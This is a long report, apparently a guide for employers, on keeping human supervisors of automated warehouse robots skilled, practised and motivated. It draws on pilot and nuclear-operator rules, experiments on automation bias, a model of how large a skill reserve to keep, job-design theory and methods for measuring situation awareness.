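| Finding out why robots have stopped | Before she restarts the fleet | Yes, though she usually has time to ask for help |

The skills that matter most here are mainly cognitive, and the pilot studies suggest that cognitive skills fade fastest. Remote driving is closer to the handling skills that pilots largely kept. An employer who arranges practice only in driving, because it is easy to schedule and observe, would protect the skill that fades more slowly.

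Workers can also gain a skill that partly makes up for the loss. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in which people who relied heavily on business software knew less about the task but more about the software. This knowledge is much more useful to a supervisor if she learns where the software tends to go wrong than if she learns only which buttons to press.

Some skills in the "no" row may still matter indirectly. A worker who has never planned a route may not recognise a bad one, just as an accountant who cannot calculate depreciation may not notice a wrong figure. People at the Finnish firm became worse at both doing the work and judging the software's results. Before deciding that route planning is unnecessary, the employer should check whether workers who cannot do it still notice when the software sends robots the wrong way.

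## Training and practice that keep the skill available

A worker needs her most important skills when the software is wrong. Because the software is rarely wrong, the job gives her little practice. Her employer has to teach her these skills before she starts and arrange practice for as long as she does the job.

### Before the first shift

A course for control desk workers should cover the site's list of known limits and what the worker would see in each case. Knowing that shiny film interferes with the scanners is more useful to a worker who has watched a robot stop in front of a film-wrapped pallet and seen what the map showed at that moment.

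Trainees need to work some things out for themselves. Bainbridge noted that operators who learn to control a plant without instruction form beliefs about how it can behave, and use them to come up with strategies to try. They need the same kind of knowledge to invent a strategy for an unusual situation. A trainee who has closed a dozen different aisles in a simulator, guessing each time where the traffic would go, has a better chance with a blockage nobody planned for than one who has memorised "if aisle 6 is blocked, close it", which works only for that aisle.

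### Letting trainees meet failures

Letting trainees see the machine fail works much better than warning them that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automatic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and tank levels, which each stayed visible for ten seconds.

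All the students first practised finding faults by hand. Before the students used the aid, the researchers warned them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how many faults they had caught. The aid worked perfectly for the other half. In the later test, it handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

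| Error in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Carried out the wrong repair | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were very small (the first row seems to compare 8 of 10 students with 2 of 11), but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had encountered faults that the aid missed had also looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

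The gap between the two groups had almost closed by the second missed fault, so the warned students learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training. The training therefore helped mainly with the first failure. It is still worthwhile in a warehouse, where the first failure may injure a picker.

The training did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Students who rejected it had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These students needed practice in interpreting the readings.

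An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, also with 24 people, exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. The trainees then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees should experience failures of each of the machine's main functions.

A later experiment with 45 people supports this. Each trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them, then took a three-hour test a week later. But people who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had learned to trust the aid whenever it raised an alarm. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

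These results fit the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey also co-wrote, that training does not prevent automation bias. Exposure to failures has the more modest benefit of reducing complacency towards the function that failed, and a few failures may be enough. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing a failure affected people more strongly than experiencing reliable service did. But none of these experiments shows whether the effect lasts through months without a failure, so an employer should repeat the exercise.

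For the warehouse, one exercise could show a blocked aisle as clear and raise no alert. Another could report a flat battery when the robot has actually stopped in front of boxes. The trainer should mix these with ordinary cases and count needless stops too, or trainees could pass by distrusting everything. To vary the kinds of failure, the trainer could use Skraaning and Jamieson's classification, which, as van Paassen and colleagues note, sorts failures by visible symptoms to help people design training scenarios.

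### Practice during the job

The simplest form of practice is to do part of the work without help. The worker could hide the software's aisle markings during a quiet hour twice a week, judge from the cameras which aisles are blocked, and compare her answers with the map. The software keeps running and the robots' brakes still work, so her mistakes put nobody at risk. She could also write down where she expects the traffic to go each time she closes an aisle, and check the map five minutes later. This takes seconds and restores some of the feedback she lost when the software took over the routes.

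A simulator can replay a real afternoon's work, let a worker overrule the software, and show how her route would have turned out, which she never learns on a live shift. It can also stage failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that an employer still has to check, task by task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases that routine work would bring.

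Rotating workers through hands-on work preserves knowledge they can't get from a screen or a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use AI agents to adopt rotation policies and processes that preserve people's knowledge of the work. A day a month on the warehouse floor would show the worker which pallets drop boxes and where pickers take shortcuts. She also needs the simulator, because a day on the floor would not give her practice at working out why ten robots have stopped.

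The amount of practice people need to keep a skill depends on how well they first learned it, how complex it is and how often they refresh it. There is no general figure, so regulators in nuclear power and aviation have had to choose their own.

### The minimum for reactor operators

Under *Subpart F—Licenses* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, an operator at a nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. All operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining cycle of up to two years.

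Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, or about 11 percent of a quarter's working time at 40 hours a week. But the rule counts all time spent doing the operator's job, and in an automated plant much of that time may be monitoring, so an operator could meet the minimum without handling any faults.

The rules separately list 27 manoeuvres and failures that operators must practise if these apply to their plant, 12 every year and 15 every two years. The annual ones include loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the others include a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunctioning automatic control system. Operators may practise on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar control layout. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while others work the controls, which makes sense if they would also direct in an emergency.

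An employer elsewhere could copy this structure more easily than the numbers. The Code of Federal Regulations does not state how much skill 56 hours preserves, and operators at research and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken another approach for advanced reactors. The new *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets no minimum number of shifts for operators to work. Each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, and the NRC has to approve it. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails stops work until they have retrained and passed. The shift minimums for existing plants were still in force in August 2026 but may change, since NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists them among the rules under revision.

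A tailored programme can fit the job better than a fixed number of practice shifts, but it depends on an outsider who can reject a weak programme. Warehouses usually have no such outsider, so a manager who wants to protect practice time in a busy month will probably find a fixed number easier to defend.

### The minimum for airline pilots

*§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. They can do these in an approved simulator.

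The US minimum for landings in 90 days is low. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested at a European airline averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days. At that rate they would make about seven in 90 days, more than twice the minimum, yet they flew less precisely by hand than short-haul pilots. The rule also does not cover the mental work of navigating without the computer, where Casner and colleagues found pilots weakest.

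In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in both training and normal flights, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined the FAA's oversight of this effort in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time. AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reported that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots could monitor the automation or fly by hand. According to Gan and Gan, the audit also found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

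In 2016, the FAA could not tell whether three years of encouraging manual flying had increased it, though it may have corrected this since. An employer can easily avoid the same mistake, because fleet software can log every minute of remote driving and every practice session. If nobody has practised since March, the log will show that workers aren't following the practice policy.

### Why a better machine leaves less skill in reserve

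Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of whether an organisation should pay for practice when its software already catches nearly everything. In the model, people and an automatic checker look for the same errors. In each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to fund, both of which cost money.

The table shows the results for three checkers after a long spell in which the checker worked:

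| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept as practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These simulated figures depend on the costs and rates of skill loss that Gan and Gan chose. The general result also depends on the checker substituting for human skill. Some tools make an expert's judgement more valuable instead, and an organisation with such a tool might keep more skill.

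The finance manager has a point, because the best checker is better overall in the model. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

This trade is worthwhile if an error does the same harm whenever it happens and errors are no more common during failures. Neither condition is certain. A botched software update could disable the checker and introduce new errors on the same day. The table also assumes that the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of that harm keeps so little skill that its people catch 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

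An employer can instead set a minimum, such as catching at least half of all errors at any time, including when the checker fails. In the model, this adds nothing to the combined cost of errors and maintaining skill with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already has enough skill to meet the minimum. With the best checker, it adds about 15 percent. The employer can set a minimum without estimating how often the checker will fail, which is hard to estimate when it has failed only once or never.

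### Calculating the reserve

A floor has to hold until help arrives. Suppose that an employer needs 1 unit of skill, that a tenth of the skill fades in each period, and that training started on the day of the failure first helps four periods later. The people it already has must cover the first decision and the next three:

| Periods since the failure | Starting with 1 unit | Starting with 1.37 units |
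|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

If skill fades by 10 percent each period, an employer that starts with exactly enough falls short after one period. To have 1 unit left after three periods, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 units, or 37 percent more than it needs.

The general formula is the required skill divided by *q*^(*L* − 1), where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. If training helped after two periods instead of four, the employer would need only 1/0.9 = 1.11 units; if it took seven, the employer would need 1/0.9⁶ = 1.88. Faster training can therefore replace part of the reserve, as can trainees already partway through a course or practice from working by hand during the failure.

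Gan and Gan calculate skill from a standard measure of how well a person can tell faulty cases from good ones. The measure counts false alarms as well as misses, so a unit of skill is not a percentage of errors caught. Suppose an employer needs people to catch 50 percent of errors while raising false alarms on 5 percent of good cases. A reserve of 1.37 times the required skill means they must catch about 60 percent of errors when the failure begins. If they start at 50 percent, they will catch only about 41 percent by the fourth decision.

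The 10 percent loss and the four periods are invented, and a period could be a week or a year. An employer has to measure its own rate of loss by testing the same people repeatedly, for instance with planted errors. With even a rough rate, it could judge whether a plan to "retrain people if we ever need to" could work in time.

### Alternatives to a human reserve

Practice costs money every week, even though the failure it prepares for may never happen. If six people share the control desk and each practises for an hour a week, the employer pays for about 300 hours a year. Gan and Gan accept that other protection can reduce the human reserve an organisation needs, sometimes to zero.

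Suspending the service during a failure is often the cheapest choice. If the fleet software goes down for an hour twice a year and the robots stand still, the warehouse loses 2,400 trips. That is 0.1 percent of the 2.4 million trips it makes in a year of 250 eight-hour shifts, which is too little to justify keeping six people in practice at planning routes for sixty robots. A hospital or a power station cannot stop so easily, so it has a stronger case for keeping staff in practice.

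When a decision can wait, workers can leave it to a specialist. If nobody on the night shift can find out why ten robots have stopped, the robots can stay where they are until a specialist arrives in the morning, as long as they aren't blocking an exit. The employer should have a contract with the specialist in advance, because without one the specialist may not come.

The worker can also be more cautious while the software is down and close any aisle she has doubts about. In the model, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6 percent of errors, up from 21.5 percent, if it accepts false alarms on 20 percent of good cases instead of 5 percent. At the higher rate, she would needlessly close 20 of every 100 clear aisles instead of 5, which a warehouse could tolerate for an afternoon but probably not for a month.

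A second automatic checker can keep working when the first one fails. If each misses 10 percent of blocked aisles for unrelated reasons, only 1 percent will get past both, but if they share a dirty camera, they may both miss the same 10 percent. Gan and Gan give a similar warning about a human reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. A second checker also makes practice seem even less worthwhile on ordinary days, though workers would still need the skill if a power cut disabled both checkers.

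Suspension, delay and extra caution all depend on somebody knowing that the checking software has failed. Everyone in the warehouse notices when it goes down, but if it marks aisle 6 as clear while boxes are lying there, the worker has no reason to stop the fleet or call a specialist unless she sees the boxes. Only an independent second checker or her own skill can catch that failure, so most of the 300 hours should go to comparing the map with the cameras.

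## Keeping supervising workers motivated and responsible

Training can teach a worker to compare the map with the cameras, but she also has to want to keep checking after the two have agreed for weeks. Her motivation depends partly on whether the job is worth doing well.

### What automation takes out of the job

Work design theory studies how the content of a job affects the person doing it. In the 1970s, Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham named five qualities that make people want to do a job well. These are autonomy to decide how to do the work, variety in the skills it calls for, a whole task to see through from start to finish, feedback from the work itself on how well the worker is doing, and meaning, which comes from a result that matters to somebody.

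Suppose that before the robots came, the same worker ran the desk by radio and chose the routes for a team of forklift drivers. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), the two jobs might score like this:

| Quality | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | 2 | She chose every route; now she sets priorities and overrules a few |
| Variety | 4 | 2 | She planned, bargained with drivers and solved problems; now she mostly watches and answers alerts |
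| Whole task | 4 | 2 | She followed an order from the shelf to the truck; now she sees only the trips that go wrong |
| Feedback | 4 | 1 | A bad route caused a jam she had to clear; now she can't tell whether a good afternoon was her doing |
| Meaning | 3 | 3 | She now protects people as well as deliveries, but on most days she sees no sign of it |

Hackman and Oldham's formula averages the scores for variety, whole task and meaning, then multiplies the result by the scores for autonomy and feedback. The old job gets (4 + 4 + 3)/3 × 4 × 4, or about 59, and the new one gets (2 + 2 + 3)/3 × 2 × 1, or about 5. The size of the drop means little, because the scores are invented and multiplying exaggerates differences. The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. Raising variety from 2 to 4 would lift the new job's total only from 5 to 6, while raising feedback from 1 to 3 would lift it to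 14. Giving a bored supervisor more kinds of work may therefore help less than giving them more feedback. The people who do the job should supply the scores, since a manager is unlikely to know how much feedback the job gives.

### Going back to work without AI

*Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, summarises four experiments that Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues reported in 2025. More than 3,500 participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) explains that some used generative AI for the first task and then did a different one alone, while others did both alone. When the AI users moved to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11 percent on average and their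 boredom rose by 20 percent. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who did both tasks alone.

The researchers think AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones, and leaves people feeling less in control. But their participants' sense of control recovered on the second task, when they were most bored, so a lack of control then cannot explain the boredom. The second task may have felt tedious after an easy one.

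A supervising worker makes the same switch whenever she turns off the software's help to practise. If she hides the aisle markings after six hours of relying on them, she may find the exercise dull and rush it. The researchers suggest doing demanding solo work early in the day and AI-assisted work later. They have not tested this advice, but an employer can follow it for free by putting practice at the start of the shift. The experiments used short writing tasks, so they do not show how months at a control desk affect motivation.

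### Robots and the meaning of work

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) uses surveys of workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries from 2010, 2015 and 2021. It compares their answers with how fast the number of robots per 10,000 workers had grown in each person's industry. Industries that buy robots may differ in other ways that affect how people feel about their work. To reduce this problem, the study predicts each industry's robot growth from growth in the same industry in other countries.

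Doubling the growth in robots was associated with a 0.9 percent fall in how meaningful people found their work and a 1 percent fall in autonomy. People's sense of competence and their relationships at work also seemed to decline, though those results were less robust. The effects are small. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a fall of 0.9 percent is less than half a point.

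Nikolova and colleagues also estimate that meaning would fall by 6.8 percent if the food industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, with 629. They get this figure by multiplying 0.9 percent by 7.5. However, their model measures robots on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes only about three doublings, so the fall would be nearer 3 percent.

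People who worked with computers in these industries did not lose autonomy. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* describes them as the people who probably control, program or oversee the robots. But the loss of meaning was much the same whatever tasks people did. A supervising worker might therefore keep her autonomy and still find the job less meaningful. This is partly guesswork, because some people who work with computers, such as a bookkeeper in a car factory, don't supervise robots.

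### Tiredness and worry in 2026

Newer surveys mostly record tiredness, worry or other people's behaviour rather than motivation. The most relevant to supervision is a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, conducted with the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI reported mental fatigue from it. People who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk. AllMind's news digest *'AI brain fry' is real* adds that 34 percent of those with this fatigue intended to quit, compared with 25 percent of the others. The survey cannot show that overseeing agents caused the fatigue, because ambitious people with heavy workloads may both take on more agents and get more tired.

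Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, found that half of technology workers felt AI had made them more capable, while the other half were unsure of their value. According to 虎嗅网's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the survey, the sample was about 6,000 and the share with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7 to 54.7 percent in a year. Respondents worried most about doing more work for the same pay, rather than about losing their jobs. A one-year rise in burnout does not show that AI caused it, and most respondents were not supervising machines full time.

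SThree's *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"* reports that 16 percent of 4,126 technical employees in five countries said they had seen colleagues leave in the past year because AI had changed their work. This is not the share of employees who left, because several people can report the same departure, and they may be wrong about the reason for it. SThree is also a recruitment company, so it has an interest in people changing jobs.

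### The feeling of causing an outcome

The sense of agency is a person's feeling that their own actions cause an outcome. Researchers can measure it by asking people directly or by having them estimate the time between an action and its effect. People judge that time to be shorter when they acted voluntarily.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular flying expertise. Each person supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading when another aircraft appeared in its path. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, the screen showed whether the change had worked, and the person estimated how long the delay had been. After every nine conflicts, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. They worked under four arrangements:

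| | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Person | Person | Person |
| Computer advises | Computer | Person | Person |
| Computer prepares | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Fully automatic | Computer | Computer | Computer |

With each step towards full automation, people judged the delay to be longer and rated their own part as smaller. At the shortest delay, their estimates of the delay did not differ significantly between levels of automation.

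People felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre when the computer prepared it than when they had chosen the heading, even though nothing happened until they pressed the button. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on approval. A worker who clicks "approve" to reopen aisle 6 makes the final decision but may not feel that it is hers. Offering real alternatives might help. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. The software could offer three ways to redirect the traffic instead of one proposal with an "approve" button.

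The participants' ratings were also accurate, since they had contributed less. An employer should therefore give workers more real influence, rather than controls that make them feel influential but change nothing, like the pseudo-options Sterz and colleagues warn about.

It is less clear how much the sense of agency affects performance. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed its loss as one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. The paper also links the sense of agency to responsibility and regret. Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

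### Blame without credit

An opaque system makes it harder for a worker to know what she has achieved. Suppose the software recommends sending the diverted robots through aisle 7, but she sends them through aisle 8 and the four o'clock truck leaves on time. Because she cannot see why the software recommended aisle 7, or how that route would have turned out, she cannot learn from her decision or take much pride in it.

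Her manager cannot give her credit either, because the records show only that the truck left on time. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers count self-esteem and recognition among the five main aspects of meaningful work in *Robots in the Workplace*. But if the truck leaves late, the records show that she overruled the software. She can be blamed for stepping in but hardly ever praised for it, so she has a good reason to leave the software alone.

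The employer can correct some of this by having the software save the route it would have taken and estimate when the orders would have arrived. The worker and her manager could then review a few of her decisions each week, including some where the software was right. The estimates come from the same software, so when the worker and her manager disagree about what happened, they should check the estimates against the camera recordings.

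### Workplaces where the job got better or worse

Two European Union agencies have studied how robots affect jobs. *Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), written for Eurofound, the agency that researches working conditions, describes cases from factories, warehouses, hospitals and other workplaces.

The best example of improvement is a factory in Lithuania, where operators used to do physical, repetitive work. Now they monitor the equipment, use its data to find bottlenecks, and fix problems themselves, which gives them more autonomy. They also work faster and to tighter deadlines, though they described this as a challenge that helped them develop their skills. The factory had changed what it looked for when hiring, so it may partly have selected people who enjoy such work.

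Automation affected managers and workers differently in two warehouses, one in Italy and one in France. Pickers now stand at fixed stations and follow the system's instructions on what to pick and where to put it. Area managers supervise the process and can still change how the system allocates work, so they may have the better job. But they still depend on the pickers, who see when boxes fall. A picker who feels like part of the machinery may not bother to press the button to report a fallen box.

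At an Italian hospital, pharmacy technicians load and supervise a robot that prepares patients' medicines. They found this more mentally demanding than their old work and felt dependent on the machine. They worked in a small, windowless room away from their colleagues, though a rotation system later reduced their isolation. They also had to call the supplier's technician for small faults they could have fixed themselves, which left them feeling powerless.

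Nikolova and colleagues describe another hospital pharmacy, where a robot had the opposite effect on technicians. Only the technicians were allowed to repair it, and they gained status and a sense of competence. The assistants, who loaded the robot, lost skill and autonomy and were not allowed to repair it even if they knew how. Two pharmacies are too few to prove it, but being allowed to repair the machine seems to matter a great deal to the people who work with it.

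*Advanced robotic automation* (Heinold, Rosen and Wischniewski, 2023), written for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), covers 11 cases at nine companies. In a Slovenian factory, a robot arm took over lifting parts of about 3 kilograms, 600 to 700 times a day, and the worker did more quality checking. In a Portuguese factory, a sewing robot saved enough time for workers to start rotating between tasks.

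Riso and Adascalitei conclude from their cases that the harm comes from management choices rather than from the technology. Yet they cite an EU-OSHA survey in which working with robots was associated with higher work intensity, more surveillance and less autonomy. Their conclusion is compatible with the survey result if managers often make poor choices. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because companies that let researchers in are likely to be the ones whose projects went well.

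### What people asked for after trying oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* also describes how oversight felt to participants in its grading workshops. The twelve participants, in four groups of three, had all graded tests before, but never with AI. After checking the AI's grades, some felt useless, bored or tired.

How participants felt depended partly on what they were trying to achieve. One participant looked for answers the AI had given too many points, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students the AI might wrongly fail, and had a better experience. An employer could apply this in the warehouse by describing the job as protecting the people in aisle 7 rather than finding the software's mistakes.

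The participants wanted a clear role, some understanding of how the AI reached its decisions, a chance to contribute something that mattered, and contact with other people. When they designed screens on paper, two groups left out an accept or reject button for each answer because they did not want to slip back into grading everything themselves. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them, and the other added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders. A shared log of odd robot behaviour would give control desk workers something to talk about and show them how the software tends to go wrong.

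The researchers suggest showing overseers what they have achieved, such as how many students passed because of a correction. This would supply the feedback most lacking at the control desk. Nobody has tested the paper designs in use, so they show only what people thought, after one short session, would help.

### Involving workers before the purchase

In every workplace that Riso and Adascalitei studied, senior managers decided to buy the robots without actively consulting the workers, so we cannot tell from these cases how much consultation helps. The Italian pharmacy technicians, however, had trouble reaching parts of the robot that they needed to restock, a problem that consultation might have caught. Riso and Adascalitei also cite earlier research in which taking part in introducing technology increased workers' trust and acceptance.

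A warehouse could borrow the fleet software for a week and have its future supervisors use it to work through the failure table. The supervisors should also ask who may restart or repair a robot, because the contract may allow only the supplier's technicians to do so. Workers may withhold what they know if they suspect that the employer will use it to automate the rest of their jobs, so an employer who wants honest answers should first tell them what it plans to do with those jobs.

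### Leaving people whole tasks

Evidence for whole tasks comes mostly from other kinds of work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study involving writers, concludes that a passive role early in a creative task can reduce satisfaction and quality, and that better writers may suffer more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research that compared supervisory, advisory and interactive ways of working with AI. In that research, people found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results.

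The warehouse worker could be responsible for the four o'clock truck from start to finish. She would decide which orders to delay, call the customers and see the truck leave. She could also take charge of a recurring failure, such as film-wrapped pallets stopping the robots. She would find the cause, ask the supplier to change the wrapping and check whether the stops end. This would give her a whole task and feedback on her work.

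But people miss more failures when they have competing duties, so the employer should give her time away from the desk for such projects while a colleague watches the fleet. The French warehouse let its workers rotate between the robot stations and other tasks such as packing and manual picking.

### Rewarding careful supervision

The Lithuanian factory pays workers bonuses for suggesting improvements and reporting problems with safety or productivity. Riso and Adascalitei give no figures for how well this works, so the bonuses are an idea to try, but this example doesn't prove they work.

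It is better to reward reports that lead to lasting repairs, and honest reports that turn out to be false alarms, than to pay a fixed sum for every caught error. Under the fixed sum, a careful worker would earn nothing on a day when the software made no errors. She would also lose money by getting a fault fixed for good, since she could no longer catch it every week.

A reward for catching errors also has to compete with any bonus for output. Suppose a worker earns 5 cents for each trip the robots complete. A two-minute stop loses 40 trips and costs her $2. If only one stop in 50 prevents a collision, she gives up $100 for each collision she prevents. The employer could offer her $100 for each one, but usually nobody can tell which stops prevented a collision. Removing the trip bonus is simpler.

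beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) quotes BCG researchers who report that some technology companies reward employees for how much AI they use, and that Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. Such a measure gives engineers an incentive to let more code through rather than stop to check it.

No experiment seems to have compared supervisors who have output targets with supervisors who do not. The argument for separating supervision from output targets rests on the conflict of interest, which is clear enough to act on. Ideally, someone other than the shipping manager would assess the desk worker on how well she investigates problems and explains her decisions. However, a worker with no stake in the deliveries may stop the fleet too readily. Her manager can discuss needless stops with her without tying her pay to them.

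Removing the bonus does not help much if the employer then gives her more robots to watch. The Lithuanian factory and both warehouses used the time saved by automation to handle more orders. Staff at the Italian hospital blamed their heavier workload on managers who had filled the saved time with other, sometimes harder tasks, rather than on the robot. An employer who wants careful supervision has to leave some of that time unfilled so the worker can check an aisle where nothing seems wrong.

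## Testing whether supervision works

An employer who gives a worker readable screens, regular practice and time to look around may still not know whether she would notice boxes in an aisle that the software marks as clear. Most workplaces cannot find this out from the records they already keep.

Suppose software asks a worker to approve 10,000 actions in a year, and ten of them are faulty. If she approves everything without looking, she will still be right 99.9 percent of the time, and she will have approved only ten more actions than if she had caught every error. Her manager could count the errors she reports instead, but that wouldn't show how many she missed. Three reports could mean she caught three errors out of three or three out of thirty.

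Gan and Gan point out that course hours and clicks do not show that anyone learned to detect errors. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, all the students had trained for the job, but about three-quarters of them still carried out the wrong repair when the diagnostic aid was wrong.

A year without accidents is weak evidence that supervision works if accidents would be rare anyway. Suppose the software wrongly marks a blocked aisle as clear once a month, and one such error in twenty would injure somebody if nobody caught it. Even with no supervisor, the chance of a year without an injury would be 0.95¹², or 54 percent.

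Suppliers' figures are unlikely to show whether supervision works. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers of AI agents largely measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

### Asking the worker what she knows

A tester can ask the worker about the situation when the right answers are known. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The worker runs a simulation until it stops without warning and her screens go blank. She answers questions from memory, and the tester compares her answers with the true state of the simulation.

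*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises asking only about things that matter to the job, in clear questions whose answers are plainly right or wrong. For the warehouse, three of them could be:

| Level of awareness | Question | How the tester checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which aisles contain a robot that has stopped? | The simulator's record of positions |
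| Understanding | Why have the robots in aisle 6 stopped: a blockage, a fault or a queue? | The event the tester put into the simulation |
| Anticipating | Which aisle will have the most robots in it five minutes from now? | The tester runs the simulation for five more minutes |

The question about aisle 6 reveals that robots have stopped there, so it has to come after the question about perception. Critics of SAGAT argue more broadly that questions can change what people notice and remember. Asking about many different things at each pause at least keeps the worker from learning which aisle to watch.

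*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, sets out how to run the method. The tester should let the simulation run for at least three minutes before the first stop, then space later stops randomly, three to six minutes apart. Each stop should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. The tester should score the three levels separately, because a worker who sees everything but anticipates nothing could otherwise get the same total as one who does moderately well at both.

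In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the tester asks one question at a time while the worker carries on with her screens in view, and records how long she takes to answer and whether she is right. A quick answer suggests that she already knew or knew exactly where to look. Testing this is arguably closer to what the job requires, since workers don't need to memorise a map that is in front of them. An employer could also use the method at the worker's real desk by having a colleague phone with a question. The drawback is that a question about aisle 6 also reminds the worker to look there.

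In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the worker rates her own awareness after the task. This takes little effort and needs no site-specific questions. However, a worker who never noticed the boxes has no reason to give herself a low rating. Most of the studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART ratings and people's answers to factual questions. The ratings seem to track confidence and workload, and people who have just done well may rate themselves more highly. They can still be useful alongside factual questions, because the two together can show when a worker is confident and wrong. She is less likely to check the camera than a worker who knows she has lost track.

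### Endsley's comparison

In 2021 Endsley published a meta-analysis comparing SAGAT with SPAM. She looked at studies that changed something expected to affect awareness, such as the display or the degree of automation, and counted how often each method detected a difference. She also looked at whether asking the questions got in the way of the work. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports these results:

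| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected the expected difference | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

Stopping the work to ask questions disturbs it less than asking during it, because a worker who answers while the robots are moving has an extra task, whereas nothing happens during a freeze. SPAM often lets people postpone a question until they are ready. This helps with the extra work, but it means that the tester samples quieter moments rather than the busy ones, when workers are most likely to miss something.

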